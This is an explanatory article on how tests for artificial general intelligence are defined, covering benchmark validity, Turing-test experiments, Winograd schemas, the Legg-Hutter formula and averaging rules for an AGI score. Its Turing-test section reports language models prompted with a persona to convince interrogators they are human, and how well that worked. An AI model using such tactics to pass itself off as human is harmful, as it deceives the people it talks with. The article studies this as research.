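# Operational tests for artificial general intelligence, and what happens when developers set the target

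## What does a test of general intelligence have to specify?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, one that could move between law, chemistry and travel planning as a person can. The term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, some researchers thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as playing chess, as the Deep Blue program did, and wanted a name for the field's older, larger goal.

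Researchers never settled what would count as reaching artificial general intelligence. Early versions of the idea included physical work such as making coffee or fixing a car. Robotics progressed slowly, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how most of the field narrowed the idea to tasks a person can do at a computer, and then to the "economically valuable" ones. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people.

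Companies, lawmakers and researchers want to decide whether a given system counts as AGI, so they substitute something they can test, as Alan Turing did when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three prominent proposals and treats them as measuring three different quantities. One grades how well a system performs and over how wide a range, another compares its profile of abilities with that of a well-educated adult, and the third measures how efficiently it learns unfamiliar tasks. A system can therefore pass by one proposal and fail by another even if every measurement is correct.

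### Temperature and the thermometer

An operational definition defines a thing by the procedure that detects or measures it. The American physicist Percy Bridgman, who made the idea famous in 1927, had a practical reason to care about it. His Harvard laboratory produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to find a new way to measure pressure before he could say what pressure he had reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) gives his strict conclusion that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so two procedures define two concepts, which should have different names. He did allow a shared name where the procedures' ranges overlap and both give the same numbers.

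Temperature shows why it matters whether a test defines a quality or only measures it. Suppose three thermometers are filled with mercury, alcohol and water, and each is marked 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, with equal degrees in between. According to a table in *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which is right, one would have to check which liquid expands evenly as it warms, and that requires a thermometer one already trusts. A strict operationalist avoids this problem by accepting three quantities, one for each liquid. Almost everyone else thinks that temperature is a single quality, that thermometers only measure it, and that at least two of these three measure it poorly.

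The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault partly solved this problem in the nineteenth century. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, he tested which kind of thermometer gave consistent readings instead of trying to establish which instrument was true. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This gave him a reason to prefer the air thermometer, though it didn't prove it correct.

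Tests of AGI are a little like the three liquids in that they agree at the ends of the scale. A pocket calculator fails all of them, and a machine that could do any job and pick up any skill as fast as a person would presumably pass them all. The systems that people argue about lie in between, where the tests give different results. But the comparison may make AGI seem better defined than it is. Physicists eventually had a theory that explained why gas thermometers could be trusted, and temperature turned out to be one thing. Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence will settle intelligence in the same way, because the word mixes description with approval. Calling a capacity intelligent partly means saying that it matters, and people disagree about which capacities do.

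Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers claim it measures. It is in question only for someone who thinks there is more to the quality than the test. If a procedure completely defines a concept, the procedure is automatically valid by convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If a company defined AGI as scoring 90% on some exam, the company could not be wrong in announcing AGI at 91%, but the announcement would add no information beyond the exam result.

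Validity also depends on who takes the test. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the candidate completes a pattern of shapes. Psychologists have good evidence that these puzzles measure people's fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls them a poor measure for machines. AI systems had done well on IQ tests for decades, often outscoring many people, while most experts still considered them less intelligent than humans.

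### The vocabulary of benchmarks

Most AI testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school-level word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. With 29 expert reviewers, they reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks were meant to measure something narrower than general intelligence, so these problems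 are probably worse for a test of AGI.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sets out a procedure from the social sciences. Researchers begin with a loose background concept, fix one meaning of it for one purpose, build an instrument for that meaning, and only then take measurements. An exam writer who goes straight from "intelligence" to a list of questions has no definition to validate the questions against.

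In AGI testing, a harness is the software that controls a model's tools, memory and inputs during a test. A private test set consists of tasks that the test's makers withhold from the public so that developers cannot train models on them. The precaution is reasonable. According to Science News, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to its test data while developing a model that then scored well on it.

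A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) attributes saturation to fixed problem sets and proposes a program that generates new algebra problems at whatever difficulty the tester wants. If a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, any human scores collected on the old benchmark are a poor guide to how people would do on the new one.

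### The choices behind a test

Anyone who sets up a test of AGI makes at least seven choices, openly or by default:

- the definition, meaning which quality the test stands in for;
- the tasks, and how many of them a system must manage before it counts as general;
- the human comparison group;
- the pass mark, which is the score at which the test counts as passed;
- the testing conditions, such as time, tools, number of attempts and harness;
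- the person or body that declares the result;
- what follows from a pass.

Published definitions of AGI usually leave parts of the test unspecified. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed ranked levels of AGI, in which a system counts as "emerging AGI" if it equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Scientific American observed that they didn't specify the tasks, how many of them a system must perform to be general, or how to establish the human skill level. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, said that finding the right tasks was still an area of active research.

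The choice of comparison group matters more than it seems to. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and online crowd workers. They would rather use the whole world's population. On their scale, the difficulty of a question is L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated from data. If B were 10, a question that one person in ten can answer would be at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer would be at level 2. This makes "human level" clearer by tying it to a stated fraction of humanity. The weak point is the estimate of p. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate p from the results of existing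 school and cognitive tests.

If the pass mark is a human group's average score, a model can pass and still make many mistakes. Romero and colleagues cite an average of about 70% for specialists answering questions in their field on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A model that scores 75% beats that average but still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Whether that counts as expert level depends on whether the tester wanted to match specialists or wanted reliable answers.

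Test conditions matter for the people as well as the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist under which anyone who cites human performance would state which people took the test, under which conditions, and how closely those conditions matched the model's. Technical work gives much less attention to the remaining two items, who declares the result and what follows from it. Aguilera Briones argues that any assessment of a definition should cover both, along with who wrote the definition and who may revise it.

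### "As good as a human at arithmetic"

These choices can greatly change a test's verdict. For example, suppose someone claims a machine is as good as a human at arithmetic.

The median adult sets a low bar. National Numeracy, a British charity, reports from a 2023 survey that 52% of people in England have at most the numeracy expected of a child leaving primary school. The median adult is therefore in that group and may be unable to work out a 10% discount. At the other extreme, Aaryan Shukla multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in his head in Dubai in December 2024, taking 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds a pair, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*.

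A test also has to specify the machine, including its harness. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of language models, the newest from 2025, on 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every unaided model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short program to do the sum and went wrong only when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Adding code execution changed the harness but left the underlying model the same.

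So an unaided model of this kind, sound on short numbers and shaky on long ones, is very likely as good as the median English adult at everyday sums. Against Shukla it loses, if long multiplications trip it up as long additions do. Let it run code and it should beat him. But then the humans can reasonably ask for a calculator, and with one in hand almost anybody can multiply eight-digit numbers, so the machine's advantage shrinks to the time it takes to press the keys. (These verdicts come from laying separate results side by side. Nobody has sat Shukla, the median adult and the models down to the same paper.)

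The calculator also changes what the test measures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, produces the survey behind the English figures and includes interactive calculators among its question types to reflect real-world demands. Once a calculator does the computing, the hard part is knowing which computation is needed. Exam setters can also reduce the difficulty of computing by choosing numbers that make the arithmetic easy, as Bean and colleagues note of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. A model's score on AIME would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

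Even the marking involves a decision. Bie and colleagues were lenient: where the true sum was 1234, they accepted "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999." Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, marked multiplication strictly, with every digit required. One small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% of their problems right on that rule. Yet its wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average, so a marker who accepted anything within 5% would have passed most of what the strict rule failed. An accountant would want the strict rule and a shopper estimating a bill would not. (Commercial models often hand larger calculations to a tool, so the figure says little about them.)

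### Three uses of a result

People use test results to learn about a system, to claim an achievement, or to trigger a duty or a payment. One benchmark can serve all of these purposes, but how much each design choice matters depends on the purpose.

Bie and colleagues wanted to learn how the models went wrong, and they traced most of the leading models' mistakes to misaligned numbers and mishandled carries. They didn't need a pass mark or a human comparison group for this. If their prompt had turned out to be bad, they or someone else could soon have tried another.

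A developer who announces that a system has reached human-level arithmetic has chosen a comparison group and a pass mark, whether or not the announcement mentions them. Readers can examine those choices and discount the claim if the choices seem to suit the developer. A bad claim can still do harm, because investors and officials act on such announcements, but it does not oblige anyone to act.

A test that triggers a payment or a legal duty has to specify whom the model is compared with, what tools it may use and how accurate it must be. Imagine a contract under which a customer owes a developer a billion dollars once the developer's model is as good as a human at arithmetic. The developer will propose comparing it with the median adult and letting it run code. The customer will propose comparing it with the mental calculator Aaryan Shukla, allowing no tools and requiring every digit to be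 correct. Both may be honest, and a researcher could defend either set of conditions. But any one of these details may decide whether the customer has to pay, so someone must have the authority to set them. Lawmakers who write "AGI" into a rule face the same problem. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions, and that the choice of definition might affect which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do.

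Researchers can publish a curve of accuracy against number length, but a contract or law requires a yes-or-no result on a particular date. When accuracy declines gradually, there is no natural point at which a model stops being as good as a human, so the pass mark has to set one, and a payment may then depend on a single percentage point.

A poor test is also harder to replace once a contract depends on it. Regnault could stop using mercury for high temperatures once he saw how its readings scattered. The parties to a contract can change tests less easily, because a new test would bring the payment forward or push it back, and one side would object. The reward also gives people a reason to work on the score itself, a problem known as Goodhart's law, and to take part in writing the test. Aguilera Briones points out that a criterion is not false just because its author profits from a particular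 verdict. It does lose independence, however, as a safety standard would if the regulated firm had drafted it.

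## What happened to the tests proposed before language models?

Alan Turing's conversation game is the oldest well-known test of machine intelligence, and machines have now passed its standard version. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing chose not to define "machine" and "think" by their ordinary usage, because an opinion poll would then settle the question, which he thought absurd.

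The game he proposed instead starts with a man and a woman who sit apart from an interrogator. The interrogator sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man played it. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator knows that one of the two is a machine and has to pick out the human.

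Turing also predicted that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People have often used this prediction as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, because it had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old from Odesa writing in his second language, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its mistakes.

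### The three-party test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, first tried a simpler game in which the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time but judged real people to be human only 67% of the time, so some interrogators were suspicious of everybody. General suspicion doesn't affect the result when the interrogator talks to two partners and knows that one is human.

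*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the two-partner version, and a journal published it with an added experiment as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human partner. The interrogator questioned both partners on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

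Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, played with and without a "persona" prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the models were still told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. For comparison, Jones and Bergen added the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules.

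| System | Interrogator chose it as the human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. By this rule, both models passed with the persona and neither passed reliably without it. By Turing's 70% figure, both models also pass without the persona if the two groups of participants are combined. Even ELIZA came close to that figure among the Prolific participants, who correctly identified the human in 73% of games against ELIZA.

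A small or careless experiment makes the coin-toss rule easier to pass. Among the undergraduates, Llama with the persona won 49 of 108 games, which counts as a pass because 108 games are too few to tell 45% from 50%. ELIZA was included to check for carelessness, since it would have won about half its games if the interrogators had been guessing. GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on this weakness, because interrogators in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more than half the time.

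### Replications and objections

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. It won 59% of its games, Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that this comparison changed both the model and the time, so either could explain the lower figure for OpenAI's model. Llama's results partly separate the two effects, because it played both lengths with the same type of prompt. Against Prolific participants, it won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the longer ones. Extra time may help interrogators a little, but with about 150 games at each length, the difference could be due to chance.

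Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) object in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that participants in the five-minute experiment switched between questioning and answering, that they earned nothing extra for being right, and that nearly a quarter of the verdicts went to ELIZA. They add that a perfect imitation of a person should win half the time, so a higher win rate shows that something is wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. Interrogators compare each partner with their ideas of what humans and AI are like, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a particular undergraduate does. Jones and Bergen concede that the human partners might have done as well as the machine if someone had also told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

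Rahimov and colleagues then built a stricter test. In their simple version, a participant chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI. In the enhanced version, the participant had five minutes with an AI and a human side by side, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus for a correct answer. When the AI was prompted to act human, the share of correct answers rose from 18 of 41 in the simple version to 22 of 31 in the enhanced one. This shows that conditions matter, but several changed at once, so we can't tell which made the difference. The AI was also very small. It was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the Llama that Jones and Bergen used. Participants were right 71% of the time in the enhanced version, so if one more had guessed wrong, this model would have met Turing's 70% figure under the stricter conditions.

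Interrogators have done better in other three-party experiments. Rahimov and colleagues describe one with no time limit, in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time, and another in which they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of only ten games. Both experiments tested older models. A useful next test would have the newest models play experienced interrogators for an hour, with money at stake. Jones and Bergen also suggest longer games, expert interrogators and incentives as next steps.

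The transcripts are more informative about what the test measures. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typing mistake. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a partner was human, so a model has to withhold many answers it could give. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

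### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disliked how much the Turing test rewarded deception. In 2011 he proposed a multiple-choice test in its place, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
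- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The question is what "it" refers to. Almost any English speaker can see at once that it is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't help, because "it" could stand for either noun. Levesque and his colleagues expected statistics about which words occur together to be little help too, because the two sentences share nearly all their words but have different answers. They thought a program would need to know that a thing has to be smaller than its container, and to apply that knowledge here. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who published a pair of this kind in 1972.

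At a competition in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, well below the 90% needed to advance. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google found a simple method that worked better. They replaced "it" with each candidate in turn and used a language model to calculate which of the two sentences was more probable. A model trained on a lot of text tends to give "the trophy is too big" a higher probability in that position than "the suitcase is too big". Their method got about 64% of a standard set of 273 sentences right.

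In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI paid online workers to write WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems, and trained a language model called RoBERTa on them. RoBERTa scored 90% on the original sentences, about as well as people do. The team also filtered WinoGrande to remove problems that a program could solve from word associations alone. On the filtered problems, the best models scored at most 79%, compared with 94% for people.

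Yanai Elazar and colleagues re-examined these successes in 2021. Ordinary scoring gives a program half marks for answering "the trophy" to both sentences, even if nothing shows that it can tell them apart. Elazar's team gave credit only for getting both right. Under this and other stricter conditions, popular language models of the time did no better than chance without special training on such problems. The team concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on the test's own format. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after being shown five examples, so the gap between models and people had become much smaller.

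### A job, a cup of coffee and a degree

Three other proposals ask a machine to do something useful. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The test is hard to game, since an employer will notice if the work is bad. It also covers a huge range of work, including plumbing and nursing, and nobody seems to have tried to run it across all occupations. Benchmarks of paid work come closest, but they sample only tasks that a person can do at a computer.

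Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, in which a machine must go into an unfamiliar, ordinary American home, find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and make a cup. The test is difficult because the home is unfamiliar. In January 2024 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot operating a pod coffee machine, which it had learned to do from videos of people. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh demonstrated a robot arm that made coffee in a kitchen where things moved around. The same year another company, Physical Intelligence, had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Robots have therefore done most parts of the coffee test separately. As of October 2026 there appears to be no published trial of the full test, in which a robot walks into a series of strangers' homes and makes coffee in each.

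Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as the human students, and earns a degree. People have tried parts of this. A Japanese project that began in 2011 built a program to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. By 2016 it scored above the average candidate on a national mock exam, but the team gave up on the Tokyo exam. Language models have since passed many exams that students sit. But a degree takes years, and a student also has to remember last term's work, attend laboratory sessions and get on with other people in group projects. In 2017 a robot called Bina48 completed one philosophy course at a Californian university, and in 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot to a four-year doctorate. No robot appears to have earned a degree on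 the same terms as its classmates.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid picking particular tasks. They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned this into a formula.

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

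Here π is the agent, a rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

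The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of program an environment needs. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Every environment has some weight, but an agent gains most by doing well in simple ones.

Nobody can compute this number exactly. Finding K(μ) requires finding a program that generates the environment μ and showing that no shorter program does. Running all the shorter programs cannot generally settle this, because some will run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones. A researcher who finds a short program for μ has an upper bound on K(μ), but generally cannot rule out a shorter program. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

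The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs, called the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose agent A earns a reward of 1 in a maze and 0 in a card game, and agent B does the reverse. On one reference machine, the maze program is 3 bits long and the card game program is 13, so these two environments add 1/8 to A's score and 1/8,192 to B's. A second machine might have card games built in, which could reverse the two lengths. The same two agents would then swap scores, putting B ahead by a factor of 1,024.

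Changing the reference machine usually has little effect on Kolmogorov complexity, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one machine to another, and a few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a long program. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the length is an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change a task's weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of reference machine can make an agent's score arbitrarily close to the highest or lowest possible, and they called the measure entirely subjective. The formula therefore still involves a choice of tasks, made by choosing a programming language.

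Legg and Joel Veness made a usable approximation of the universal intelligence measure in 2011. They fixed a very simple programming language as the reference machine, generated random programs in it as environments, and averaged each agent's rewards across them. The test ranked some basic learning algorithms in a sensible order. Modern language models and people might both do badly on it, because the environments consist of meaningless symbols. François Chollet later defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure also covers ability across tasks, but it accounts for prior knowledge and experience.

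### Did critics move the goalposts?

Many people in AI see a pattern in this history: a sceptic names something that only real intelligence could do, a machine does it, and the sceptic then says it never required intelligence. On this reading, the sceptics would never accept any standard. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is remembered for saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four UC San Diego scholars from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science have concluded that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards, and that they ask why this conclusion provokes such strong reactions.

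The other reading is that the tests were at fault. People chose chess, conversation and working out what pronouns refer to because humans use general intelligence for them, and assumed that a machine would have to do the same. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and so would be able to do more than play chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. The match showed that Hofstadter's prediction was wrong, not that Deep Blue was generally intelligent.

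The two readings are compatible, since one is about the critics' honesty and the other is about the tests. Dated statements are the best evidence about honesty. A critic has moved the goalposts if they said before a test that a pass would be enough, then changed position afterwards without giving a reason. Critics who objected beforehand, such as the philosopher John Searle, did not do this, even if their objections were wrong. Searle argued in 1980, long before any program could hold a good conversation, that a machine could pass the Turing test by manipulating symbols it did not understand.

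One way to judge the tests is by whether they rank systems sensibly, and by that standard Jones and Bergen's results are fairly damaging to the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human about as often as they chose GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA mostly rephrases people's statements as questions. A page of instructions about slang and shyness also doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model any more capable. The test does seem to work well as a measure of whether a machine can pass for a stranger in a short online chat.

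A system that passes a test because it has the general ability should also handle close variants of the test and other tasks that need the same ability. The models of 2019 failed this check on Winograd's sentences, so sceptics had a good case then. Their case weakens when later models handle the variants without special training. A sceptic who still says that the test measured something narrower should be able to name a related task at which the newest models fail.

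This works best if the sceptic names the task before anyone has tried it, and the coffee test is a good opportunity to do so. A sceptic could say today whether a robot that makes coffee in twenty unfamiliar homes would be generally intelligent and, if not, which ordinary household job it could not do.

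## Can a battery of cognitive tests yield an AGI score?

A machine can pass a single test without having much general ability, as the models of 2019 did with Winograd's sentences. Psychologists reduce that risk when assessing people by combining the results of many different tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to machines. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking, and scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% counts as AGI. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI; Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the score.

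### Ten abilities from human testing

The theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember word lists well also remember pictures better than their overall performance would predict, a psychologist may attribute both to one memory ability. About a century of such studies produced a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this hierarchy.

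Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the broad level and made each worth 10 points out of 100. They left out physical skills, and they left out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
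| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
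| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The battery divides each ability into narrower ones worth a few points each. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 scored seven of these ten points, losing two for induction and the one for adaptation. Under memory retrieval, both models lost all four points for avoiding invented facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

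Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has just learned. Developers can work around this, for example by giving a model a very long transcript or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the missing ability and will fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

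The definition has no fixed question set. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and a grader is supposed to use the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't simply train a model on the answers, and the battery should go out of date more slowly than an ordinary benchmark. But the total depends partly on the grader's judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Their own total for GPT-5 has changed slightly from the 58% in the first version of the paper.

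Nobody appears to have published scores for models newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% figure is a poor guide to the models of 2026. In October 2025, they wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. That year is nearly over, but the forecast can't be checked without newer scores.

### How the averaging rule changes the score

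GPT-5's total of 57% is the arithmetic mean of its ten scores, which are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Because the scores are averaged, full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory storage.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence should not allow this trade. The geometric mean rules it out, because it multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root:

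(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

One zero makes the whole product zero. By this rule GPT-5 scores 0%, and so does GPT-4.

Fourati's own measure combines lenient and strict rules. It starts from the power mean,

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten results and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which depends even more on the weakest results. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this coherence-based measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%, using the scores from the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper.

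Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0% because the calculation replaces every zero with one in a million. Using one in a billion would halve that score. The coherence-based score is much less sensitive to this substitution, and GPT-5 still gets about 22% if the zero is left unchanged.

The same formulas can be applied to some imaginary systems, which make up the last three rows here.

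| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with 1 point out of 10 for memory storage | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| A system with 30% on every ability | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A system with nine perfect results and one zero | 90% | 0% | just under 40% |

Which system is ahead depends on the averaging rule. A system that scored 30% on every part of the battery would be far behind GPT-5 on the arithmetic mean but ahead of it on the other two. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score roughly doubled, more than tripled or stayed at zero, depending on the rule.

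The row with one extra point shows a problem with using the geometric mean. If a more generous grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage instead of zero, the arithmetic mean would rise by one percentage point and the geometric mean by 49. A rule this sensitive near zero needs very precise measurements there, and a battery that people grade by judgment doesn't supply them.

Fourati has a good reason for wanting a stricter rule, though. Abilities depend on each other, and a system may be only as useful as its weakest part. For example, after brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could hardly form new lasting memories. He still scored above average on an IQ test, yet he needed care for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They write that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be functionally impaired, that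 their total "could be misleading", and that anyone reporting it should also report the ten separate results.

But a zero doesn't always mean a lack of general intelligence. A person blind from birth, for example, might score zero for visual processing and so have a geometric mean of zero. Whether to add or multiply the scores seems to depend on what the system will be used for. Multiplying makes more sense if a job needs all ten abilities at once, because a missing one ruins the result. Adding makes more sense if the work divides into tasks that need different abilities, because the system can still do some of them well.

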